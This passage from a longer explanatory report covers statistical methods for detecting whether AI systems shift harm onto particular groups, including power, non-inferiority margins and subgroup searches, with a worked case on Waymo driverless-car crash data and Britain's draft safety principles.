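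The composition part can also reflect harm. If group B's patients left the second clinic because its AI kept turning them away, its figures would no longer include their illnesses, even though they were still sick. An evaluator should therefore follow everyone who was eligible at the start, including those who leave.

### Why the best possible model can score differently

Differences in the mix of cases also complicate disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's results separately for each group. Suppose 2% of a clinic's easy cases and 60% of its hard cases are ill. The best guess is "healthy" for easy cases, which is wrong 2% of the time, and "ill" for hard cases, which is wrong 40% of the time. No model with the same information can do better. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B are hard cases, the error rates are 5.8% and 21%, although the model treats similar patients identically.

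Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that such differences are to be expected from even the best model whenever real disparities make the groups' data differ. More data will not remove them. The researchers propose a weighted comparison:

T_g = group g's average result − everyone's average result, weighted to resemble group g

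In the example, weighting all patients so that half are hard cases gives an error rate of 21%, the same as group B's. T is therefore zero, and the mix of cases explains the whole gap.

An evaluator should choose what to weight by based on why the groups differ. Matching patients' recorded characteristics works if the same record implies the same risk in every group. If illness is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone, the evaluator should match on illness instead, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. Sometimes neither works, because the same record implies a different risk in each group. In American census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that recorded characteristics accounted for much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity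 as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

The researchers acknowledge that a T of zero does not show that the model is good. A bad model can pass the test if it makes the same mistakes about similar people in both groups. If the data are unrepresentative, both the plain and the weighted comparison may be wrong unless the evaluator knows how the bias arose.

Explaining a disparity does not rule out a risk shift. Suppose doctors, who could examine patients and notice things that are not in the records, had previously been wrong about 8% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. Their error rates would have been 10.2% in group A and 19% in group B. The best possible model reduces group A's rate to 5.8% but raises group B's to 21%. With nine times as many people in A as in B, total errors fall by about a third. T is still zero, even though the model has shifted risk onto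 group B.

### Unequal records of harm

All these methods measure recorded harm, and the records may be more complete for some groups than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, cites a study of asthma prediction in which relevant records were missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off ones. The model's balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children, partly because of these missing records.

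If the clinic always records half of group B's cases, its figures under System X rise from 10 to 13 per 1,000 instead of from 20 to 26. The percentage increase is right, but the number of extra cases is half what it should be. A change in the share of cases recorded can hide the increase entirely. If the clinic recorded 80% of group B's cases before System X and 60% afterwards, the recorded rate would fall from 16 to 15.6 while the true rate rose by 30%. The AI itself could cause this drop in recording by giving group B fewer check-ups, which leaves fewer chances to discover the cases it missed. Random assignment would not correct the resulting error.

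Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more than studies of new arrests, because arrests depend on how heavily police patrol an area and many crimes go unreported. The Allegheny results have a similar weakness. Rittenhouse and colleagues defined errors by whether the agency later removed a child from home, an official decision that may reflect the same biases as the investigation. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which are more independent of the agency but still miss children whom nobody takes to a doctor. At the clinic, an evaluator could test a random sample from each group for illnesses missing from the records, both before and after the AI is introduced.

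## Small groups, unlisted groups and hidden individual harm

Even with complete records and a sound baseline, a trial can miss a real rise in harm because the group it affects is small. Suppose the clinic tests System X by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it. The number of patients it needs in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₀(1 − h₀) + h₁(1 − h₁)] / (h₁ − h₀)²

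where h₀ is the harm rate without the system and h₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false finding if the system changes nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a change of the assumed size.

The clinic needs about 9,200 patients per arm to show the fall in total harm from 11 to 7.1 per 1,000. It needs about 9,800 members of group B per arm to show the rise in that group's harm from 20 to 26 per 1,000. Only a tenth of the clinic's patients belong to group B, so a trial with 9,200 patients per arm would include about 920 of them in each. That trial has an 80% chance of showing System X's overall benefit but only about a 14% chance of showing its harm to group B. Recruiting enough members of group B in proportion to their share of patients would take 98,000 patients per arm, so recruiting extra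 people from group B is much cheaper.

### What "no significant increase" leaves open

In a typical run of the first trial, group B would have about 18 cases without System X and 24 with it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, would run from a fall of about 8 per 1,000 to a rise of about 20. The clinic could truthfully report no significant increase, even though the data would also be compatible with a near doubling of group B's rate. A rise would have to be about 23 per 1,000 for this trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

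According to *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit can find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The output looks the same in each case. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same built-in gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing each group's size and the smallest gap the test could have found, and calling a group "unresolved" when the test finds nothing.

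*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a system refuses half of all applicants and a group has four members, it would refuse all four by chance one time in 16 (6.25%), which is not significant at the 5% level. For such groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking at how the system reaches its decisions, which features it uses and what staff are known to do with the results.

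### Non-inferiority tests

Drug regulators have a test that reverses the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority test, researchers state beforehand the largest increase in harm they would tolerate, known as the margin, and the new treatment passes only if the data rule out an increase that large. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) covers safety as well as effectiveness in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). For group B, the condition is

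estimated change + 1.96 × standard error < M

where M is the margin and the left-hand side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the clinic sets M at 2 per 1,000, a tenth of group B's baseline rate. In the first trial the upper limit would be around 20 per 1,000, so System X would fail, even though the same data showed no significant increase. A larger trial wouldn't help System X, because the true increase is 6 per 1,000. System Y, which lowers group B's rate to 16 per 1,000, would have an 80% chance of passing with about 7,700 members of group B per arm.

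If a system left group B's rate at exactly 20 per 1,000, a trial would need about 77,000 people in each arm to meet the margin, and the two arms together would need more people than the group contains. Even if all 100,000 members took part, the smallest margin the trial could meet with 80% power is about 2.5 per 1,000. Choosing 2.5 for that reason would be bad practice according to the EMA, which says researchers should instead admit that they cannot show what they hoped to show.

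A margin that is too wide lets harmful systems pass. With M at 8 and all of group B in the trial, the interval for System X would run from about 4.1 to 7.9, so X would pass even though the trial showed that it harms the group. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes a result of this kind, but deals only with effectiveness. An evaluator should therefore report the whole interval as well as the verdict.

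Careless trials also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If doctors ignore the AI's advice, or the clinic records only half of group B's cases, the measured difference between the two arms shrinks. This makes an effect harder to find in an ordinary test, but in a non-inferiority test it can make a harmful system look safe.

The MASAI trial tested a medical AI this way. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading of each scan by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the rates of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to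 1.18. The margin was a 20% increase, or a ratio of 1.20, so the AI passed narrowly because the upper end of the interval was just below it.

That conclusion applies to all the women together. A subgroup one-tenth the size, with the same ratio, would have an interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.3 and would fail by a wide margin. The trial offers some reassurance about smaller groups, since the improvement in the share of cancers detected was consistent across ages and breast densities.

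### Who should set the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, and Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, ask "acceptable to whom?" They advise a trial that tests whether some heart patients can safely do without an implanted defibrillator. They calculate that its margin would allow a yearly death rate of up to about 5.26% without the device, compared with 4.75% with it, because patients would avoid the device's complications. They conclude that patients are the obvious people to judge whether this is worthwhile.

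According to a systematic review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, 0.3% of trials cited patients' values to justify the noninferiority margin in 2014, and 20.7% did in 2019. Another review, *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, recommends that a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers set the margin in advance.

When a system shifts risk between groups, it matters which patients are asked how much added risk is acceptable. A heart patient who accepts a slightly higher risk of death gets something in return, but under System X group A gets the benefits and group B bears the added risk. A panel drawn from all the clinic's patients would be nine-tenths group A. The reasons for asking patients are therefore reasons for asking group B, whose members may reasonably tolerate very little added risk.

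Willems and colleagues warn that too narrow a margin can also do harm, because it keeps better treatments from replacing existing ones. On the clinic's figures, System Y would still have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of zero and about 17,300 members of group B per arm. But a system that left group B no better or worse off would almost always fail, whatever the size of the trial, because a zero margin in effect requires proof that the group benefits.

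### Testing many groups at once

An evaluator who tests 26 separate groups at the 5% level has a 74% chance of at least one false finding, even if the system has changed nothing. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at about the 0.2% level. With 9,800 members of group B per arm, this stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting System X's harm to them from 80% to 38%, and restoring the 80% chance takes about twice as many people.

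The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to audits of this kind, is less strict than Bonferroni. A test's p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the system had no effect. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its position divided by m, times 5%. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and flags that group and all those before it. If five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

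The procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, so an evaluator accepts a few false alarms to find more real harm. Groups often overlap, since the same person can be old, female and poor. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that in large samples the limit still holds for overlapping groups when the outcome has only two values, such as harmed or unharmed.

If a system must pass a non-inferiority test in every group, the chance of approving one that harms some group by more than the margin stays at or below 2.5%, however many groups there are. But a harmless system becomes less likely to pass as the number of groups grows. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 26 independent tests, it has only a 0.3% chance of passing them all.

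Combining traits creates more groups with fewer people in each. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared how accurately two models ranked patients' risk of death in 158 groups of intensive-care patients, using test data from about 50,000 admissions. The gap in accuracy was clearly above a preset minimum in nine groups, but only one of them, heart patients of all ages, had adequate statistical power. The group with the largest estimated vulnerability, heart patients aged 80 or over, was too small for a firm conclusion. The study measured disagreement between models rather than harm, but a search for harm in such small groups would face the same shortage of patients.

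### Borrowing data from other groups

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Its method estimates all the groups together, so data on women and on older people both inform the estimate for older women. The paper reports that this was considerably more accurate than analysing each group separately, and usable for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

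Hierarchical models, a common way to do this, pull each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the simplest version,

estimate = w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (average of all groups), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is how much the true changes vary between groups and s is the standard error of the group's own result. The less data a group has, the larger s becomes and the more the estimate depends on everyone else.

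Shrinkage reduces the average error across groups, but it can hide harm to a group that differs from the others. Suppose the true rise in group B is 6 per 1,000, and the first trial finds that rise with a standard error of 7. Across many groups, the average change is a fall of 4, and the standard deviation of the true changes (τ) is 3. Group B's own result then gets a weight of 0.16, and the estimate for the group is a fall of 2.4. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8 to a rise of 3, which excludes the true rise of 6. With 9,800 members of group B per arm, the weight increases to 0.66 and the estimate becomes a rise of 2.6.

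Some newer models borrow less where groups differ. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates educational results for small populations, uses the data to set how much to borrow for each relationship in the model. This should help when there is enough data to reveal the difference, but a very small group may not have enough. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that estimates of this type may be more accurate, but prefers confidence intervals because they better support statistical and ethical judgements. An evaluator can publish both the shrunken estimate and the confidence interval, and treat a group whose own result points to harm as unresolved even if the shrunken estimate looks reassuring.

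### Searching for groups nobody listed

A system can help every listed group and still harm people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a third clinic has four equally large groups of patients, and an AI system changes their harm rates as follows.

| Change in cases per 1,000 | Under 60 | 60 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −10 | +4 | −3 |
| Men | +4 | −10 | −3 |
| Both sexes | −3 | −3 | −3 |

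The system made half the patients worse off, but audits by sex and by age would find that women, men, younger patients and older patients each gained overall. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), the founding study of this problem, proposed algorithms that search a large class of possible groups instead of checking a short list.

One approach splits the records by whichever trait best separates good results from bad, then splits each part again. *FairTree* (2026) uses this approach to find groups in which a model makes larger errors. In simulations with 500 cases, one version was still good at finding the affected group when that group made up only 20% of the sample. A rival method, SliceLine, found the difference at most 36.2% of the time, even when the two groups were the same size. An evaluator looking for a risk shift would have to search for differences between the trial's arms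 instead of large errors.

In the table, neither age nor sex alone separates those who gained from those who lost, so a search that picks the best single split at each step may never find the pattern. The search has to consider combinations of traits from the start, which means testing many more groups.

A search that tries many groups will nearly always find one that looks harmed. If a system had no effect on 100 separate groups, each with 920 people per arm and a baseline rate of 20 per 1,000, the worst-looking group would typically show a rise of about 16 per 1,000. An evaluator should use the search only to suggest groups, then test those few on fresh data. One way to do this is to set aside half the records before the search, though that leaves less data for finding small groups. The evaluator should also report the estimate from the fresh data, because the search picks out groups whose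 results chance has exaggerated.

### Harm within a group

If the harm rate in a group stays the same, the AI may have affected nobody, or it may have helped some members and harmed as many others. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how much a trial can reveal about this. The fraction negatively affected is the share of people who suffer a harm with the new system that they would have escaped without it. No trial can measure it exactly, because nobody experiences both versions, but the harm rates put limits on it:

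lowest possible fraction = average of max(h₁(x) − h₀(x), 0)

highest possible fraction = average of min(1 − h₀(x), h₁(x))

Here h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the harm rates without and with the system among people with recorded characteristics x, and the average is over everyone. The lower limit counts only the net rise in groups whose harm rate rose. The upper limit assumes that, as far as the rates allow, the people harmed with the system would have escaped harm without it.

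Under System X, total harm falls by 3,900 cases, but at least 600 people must have suffered a harm they would otherwise have escaped. This lower limit comes entirely from group B, where it is 6 per 1,000; in group A it is zero. The upper limit is all 7,100 people who suffer the harm under X. For System Y, the limits are zero and 7,900. Y makes neither group worse off, but the rates alone can't rule out that all 7,900 people who suffer the harm under Y would have escaped it without the system.

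That extreme is implausible, since people at high risk without the AI are probably also at high risk with it. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) shows how assumptions about this link can narrow the range. When harm is rare, though, a mild assumption barely narrows it. If we assume only that outcomes with and without the AI are not negatively correlated within each group, System X's upper limit falls from 7,100 to about 7,000. Under the strongest assumption, that the two outcomes are as positively correlated as the rates allow, it falls to 600.

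More detailed records can raise the lower limit on the share of people harmed. At the third clinic, an evaluator who knew only patients' sex, or only their age, would get a lower limit of zero. An evaluator who knew both would get 2 per 1,000, because half the patients belong to groups whose rate rose by 4 per 1,000. Kallus found the same effect in data from a French trial of job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower limit was zero without the participants' characteristics, but with them it was above zero even after allowing for chance, so the move would have kept some people from finding work in that time.

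The lower limit can exceed zero only if some recorded group gets worse on average, so it can't prove harm that doesn't show up in any recorded group's average. It adds up the harm across groups but doesn't identify which individuals were harmed.

Researchers also disagree about whether this is the right definition of harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives and distinguishes it from definitions that count only a worse average effect, and from those based on whether the treatment caused a bad outcome that has already happened. System Y harms neither group under the average-effect definition, but under Kallus's it may harm thousands of people, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand from the people it helped. The average is the more practical basis for a decision because it can be measured, but it doesn't show whether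 the AI made a particular person's case worse.

When chatbots adapt to each user, even deciding what counts as harm is difficult. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems*, argues that audits by broad categories such as race or gender wrongly assume that members of a group experience harm in the same way. Two people from the same group may interpret the same reply differently, and one person's view can change. A user might at first enjoy food recommendations based on their culture and later find them reductive.

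Cha's position paper doesn't measure how often audits miss such harm. It concerns harm that users recognise and report themselves, so it doesn't apply to an illness that a clinic fails to notice. Cha proposes ways for users to report problems during a conversation and for communities to stay involved after a product's release. Such reports could reveal differences that no demographic category captures, but, like entries in an incident database, they would not give a harm rate on their own. Cha also warns against relying on the chatbot to learn each person's idea of harm, because users from minority groups would have to explain more and give up more privacy.

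## Driverless cars: a worked case

Crashes are easier to count than hurtful chatbot replies. They usually cause damage and sometimes lead to a police report, and in the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report their cars' crashes to the federal government. Driverless cars are therefore a good test of whether evaluators can detect a risk shift in practice.

Driverless cars could make their passengers safer at the expense of people outside. A bull bar, the metal frame that some owners fit to the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle in a collision but can make the impact worse for a pedestrian. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) uses the bull bar as a comparison for autonomous cars. Software could have a similar effect through ordinary driving. Rahwan says in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley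 problem* that a car's lane position, or how aggressively it overtakes, can change the risk to cyclists. A car that kept well away from lorries by driving closer to the cycle lane would protect its passengers and endanger cyclists.

Bonnefon and colleagues also quote the first two principles of Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles. The first makes safety for all road users the main purpose of the technology. The second allows licensing only if the technology is expected to cause less harm than human driving. A car that shifted risk onto cyclists could meet the second principle but fail the first.

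The campaign group Cycling UK expects driverless cars to shift harm onto people outside them if governments approve the cars too early. In *Self-driving vehicles*, its policy director, Roger Geffen, argues that the cars may soon be better than people at avoiding other vehicles, but will take much longer to learn to predict the actions of pedestrians and cyclists, who communicate through eye contact and hand signals. He warns that if regulators looked only at the overall record, people in vehicles would become safer while pedestrians, cyclists, children, and older and disabled people were put at greater risk. The article seems to date from late 2022, and driverless cars have now driven enough for researchers to begin checking the prediction.

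### Sixty-four crashes

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published enough mileage data.

For most of the study period, companies had to report any physical contact involving their automated cars, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read 736 reports of crashes involving automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. About 22% met this test, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered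 about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. This gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Both comparisons leave out motorways.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
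| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, slightly more than the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. With one fewer crash, its rate there would have been about half the human rate. The Austin figures are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so they are no evidence that the city's residents are worse off.

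The mix of cities explains almost none of the overall difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo did almost a third of its driving in San Francisco, compared with about an eighth for the human drivers. To adjust for this, we can apply each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there. Human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over those miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

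### People outside the car

Teoh and colleagues also give results by type of road user. The expected numbers below are the human rate for all four cities multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |
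| Anyone | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

The study neither shows a shift of risk onto cyclists nor rules one out. Total crashes fell by 68% while crashes with cyclists rose by 19%, but the rise is based on only three crashes, and with two it would have been a 21% fall. The interval for cyclists runs from a 62% fall to nearly a fourfold rise. The study doesn't establish an improvement for pedestrians either. Combining the three groups gives five crashes against an expected 9.3, which is still too few to exclude an increase, and would hide any difference between the groups.

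The cyclists' ratio is probably too high because companies had to report even trivial contact with a cyclist or pedestrian, whereas a human driver who brushes against a cyclist may tell nobody. Screening the reports should have removed some of these cases, but the researchers deliberately kept the doubtful ones. Across all companies, only five crashes with cyclists passed the screening, and only one passed clearly. Three of the five involved driverless Waymo cars, so at least two of these were doubtful. If only clear cases were counted, Waymo's ratio would be 0.4 at most.

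The researchers judged that the automated car was, or might have been, the main contributor to three of the five cyclist crashes, compared with 23 of the 159 crashes of all kinds that passed the screening. Five crashes are far too few to support a conclusion, but they justify a close look at each new report involving a cyclist. There is no comparison for people on electric scooters and similar devices, because the police records did not identify them.

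### Cars with nobody in them

In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the car was empty. Nobody was reported hurt in 25 of those 31, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Having no one inside to injure lowers the injury rate per mile even if the car drives no better than a person would, but an empty car is just as dangerous to a cyclist as a full one. Total injuries could therefore fall partly because the cars are empty, and that part of the fall would not benefit people outside.

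This probably explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle fell about as much as crashes with injuries.

Empty cars also add traffic. Suppose a driverless taxi travels two miles for every mile with a passenger, and hits 20% fewer cyclists per mile than a private car. It would then hit 60% more cyclists for each mile with a passenger. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That figure does not follow from an 80% lower crash rate. If the taxis only replaced human driving, they could travel almost five miles for each mile replaced before crashes increased.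 But if passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, every mile by taxi adds some risk for cyclists.

### A different benchmark

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It counts crashes in which someone was injured.

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
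| With cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Rear-end, between vehicles | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Injury crashes of all kinds fell by 82%. On these figures, no risk has shifted onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and all three groups gained at least as much as the average. Even allowing for chance, the nine crashes with cyclists imply a reduction of at least 74% if the expected number is right. Contrary to Geffen's prediction, one of the smallest improvements was in rear-end collisions, which mainly injure people in vehicles.

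The extra miles are not the main reason this result differs from the IIHS study's. Waymo was already reporting 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists after 56.7 million miles, only slightly more than the study covered, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport.

The two sources count different crashes and use different baselines. IIHS includes crashes without injuries if they are serious enough to report. Waymo counts only injury crashes, and raises the human figure to account for the 32% that are not reported to police. IIHS compares Waymo with human driving across each urban area, so its San Francisco baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most.

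Waymo's baseline for human drivers' crashes with cyclists is almost five times the rate in the IIHS study. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 0.05 such crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline is 0.24, even though it counts only crashes with injuries, and it would still be about 0.16 without the allowance for unreported crashes. If the IIHS rate applied to Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists instead of 65. Waymo's nine crashes would then be about a third fewer than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

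Waymo's baseline is in principle the more relevant one, because the comparison should be with human drivers on the same streets. Dense districts are likely to have more cyclists than the suburbs, so an average for the whole urban area probably understates the danger to cyclists in those districts. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the mileage and the list of crashes, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

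At least one problem could make the baseline too high. Waymo can't adjust it for the time of day, so if its taxis do more of their driving late at night, when fewer people cycle, they would meet fewer cyclists than the baseline assumes. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which is consistent with more night driving but doesn't prove it. Still, the expected number of 65 would have to be almost four times too high for nine crashes to be compatible with an increase. A shift of harm onto cyclists as a group therefore looks unlikely for Waymo, though an independent street-by-street comparison would be better evidence.

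Waymo's count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. A cyclist who swerved round a stopped taxi and fell would not be counted.

None of this applies automatically to other companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless taxi run by Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS found 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars that passed its screening, but without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether the crash rate was high.

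### How many miles would settle it

Suppose driverless cars really do hit cyclists 20% less often than human drivers, a ratio of 0.8. The upper end of the 95% interval is approximately

upper limit = measured ratio × e^(1.96 / √n)

where n is the number of driverless crashes with cyclists. The human figure comes from 11,198 crashes and adds almost no uncertainty. To rule out an increase, the upper limit must be below 1. If the true ratio is r, the chance of this is about even when

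n = (1.96 / ln r)²

For a ratio of 0.8, n is about 77. At the IIHS study's rates, driverless cars would have 0.04 such crashes per million miles, so they would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles to have 77. That is seven times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

| True ratio | Crashes for even odds | Miles for even odds | Miles for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 320 million | 650 million |
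| 0.8 | 77 | 1.9 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 0.9 | 346 | 7.6 billion | 15.6 billion |

This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. If the true ratio were 0.8, using the 20% margin from the Swedish breast-screening trial would mean that only about 23 crashes, or 580 million miles, were needed for an even chance of passing. The mileage needed also depends on the baseline crash rate. If human drivers hit cyclists as often as Waymo's figures imply, 77 crashes would take about 400 million miles. Waymo's result is already conclusive on its own baseline because the measured ratio, 0.14, is so far below 1.

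Software can also change a lot over 1.9 billion miles. Waymo combines results from all its software versions because separate results would be less precise, so a new version that was worse for cyclists could go unnoticed for some time. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the federal reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. The researchers want companies to report mileage for each location every month, and they don't think their own method of reading every report is sustainable.

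### Children, wheelchair users and skin tone

Neither source breaks down its results by age, disability or skin tone. A system could be safer for pedestrians in general but worse at noticing a child or someone in a wheelchair. Waymo had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, which limits how many people this could have affected. If children make up more than about 8% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, Waymo hit fewer children than expected even if all seven crashes involved a child. But if a group makes up only 2%, human drivers would have injured about two of its members. Waymo could have injured six, three times as many, and the total would still have been seven instead of 93.

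American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

In 2025 the British government asked for evidence on how driverless cars would affect groups that equality law protects. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the replies, which contain more concerns than measurements. Respondents worried that sensors might miss children because they are short, or fail to identify people with wheelchairs, mobility aids or guide dogs. Several mentioned facial recognition software that fails on non-white faces. That comparison is only suggestive, since a car has to detect a person, not work out who it is. Some respondents acknowledged that there was little direct evidence.

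Waiting for enough crashes to compare such small groups would be slow and would mean learning from people's injuries. Developers could instead stage the same crossing many times with dummies that differ in height, skin tone or wheelchair use, and record how far away the car is when it first detects each one. Late detection would show which groups to investigate first, though it would not prove that more people in those groups get hurt, because the car may still have time to stop.

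### Britain's draft principles

Britain is considering a rule about how risk is distributed between road users. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must consider a set of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself on public roads. The Act requires these principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. A car that shifted risk onto cyclists could still meet the aim of better overall safety.

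The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026. The sixth is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In explaining the principle, the department goes further and says that overall improvement should not make any group less safe, which would rule out every increase. The principle itself rules out only disproportionate increases, and doesn't define what they should be proportionate to. A 5% rise in risk for cyclists might be judged disproportionate because risk fell so much for everyone else, or acceptable for the same reason.

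The call for evidence had asked whether the principles should include one on equality and fairness. Of the 59 people and organisations that answered, 85% said yes and 10% said no, according to the Department for Transport. Those who said yes were supporting the general idea, since the present wording did not exist yet. No organisation that responded to the call classed itself as a disability group.

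Some opponents said that draft United Nations rules already covered fairness, so another requirement would add complexity without making anyone safer. Others thought fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that the principles should simply protect all citizens. The first objection is reasonable if the international rules require results for each group. But a principle that covered only citizens as a whole would allow risk to shift from one group to another.

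Several respondents wanted crash data broken down by type of road user, and some wanted the records to include protected characteristics such as disability. The draft does not settle what data the government will collect, although the Act requires the government to publish an annual report on the cars' performance.

The government also declined to set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that crash rates vary between roads and some police data are unreliable, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. The mileage needed for cyclists supports the first argument. These are reasons not to make a number a condition of approval, but the government could still state how large an increase it would tolerate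 once enough cars are on the road. Without such a figure, officials could disagree about whether the same results for cyclists showed that the cars had broken the sixth principle.

The principles are still a draft, and the consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports them as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the final version for approval in 2027.

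## Ratios, differences and inequality indexes

Britain's draft principle requires judging whether a rise in risk is "disproportionate". To do that, evaluators need a disparity statistic, a number that summarises how unequally harm is spread. These are the simplest ones for the clinic.

| | No AI | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's rate divided by A's (ratio) | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| B's rate minus A's, per 1,000 (difference) | 10 | 21 | 9 |
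| B's share of all cases | 18% | 37% | 20% |

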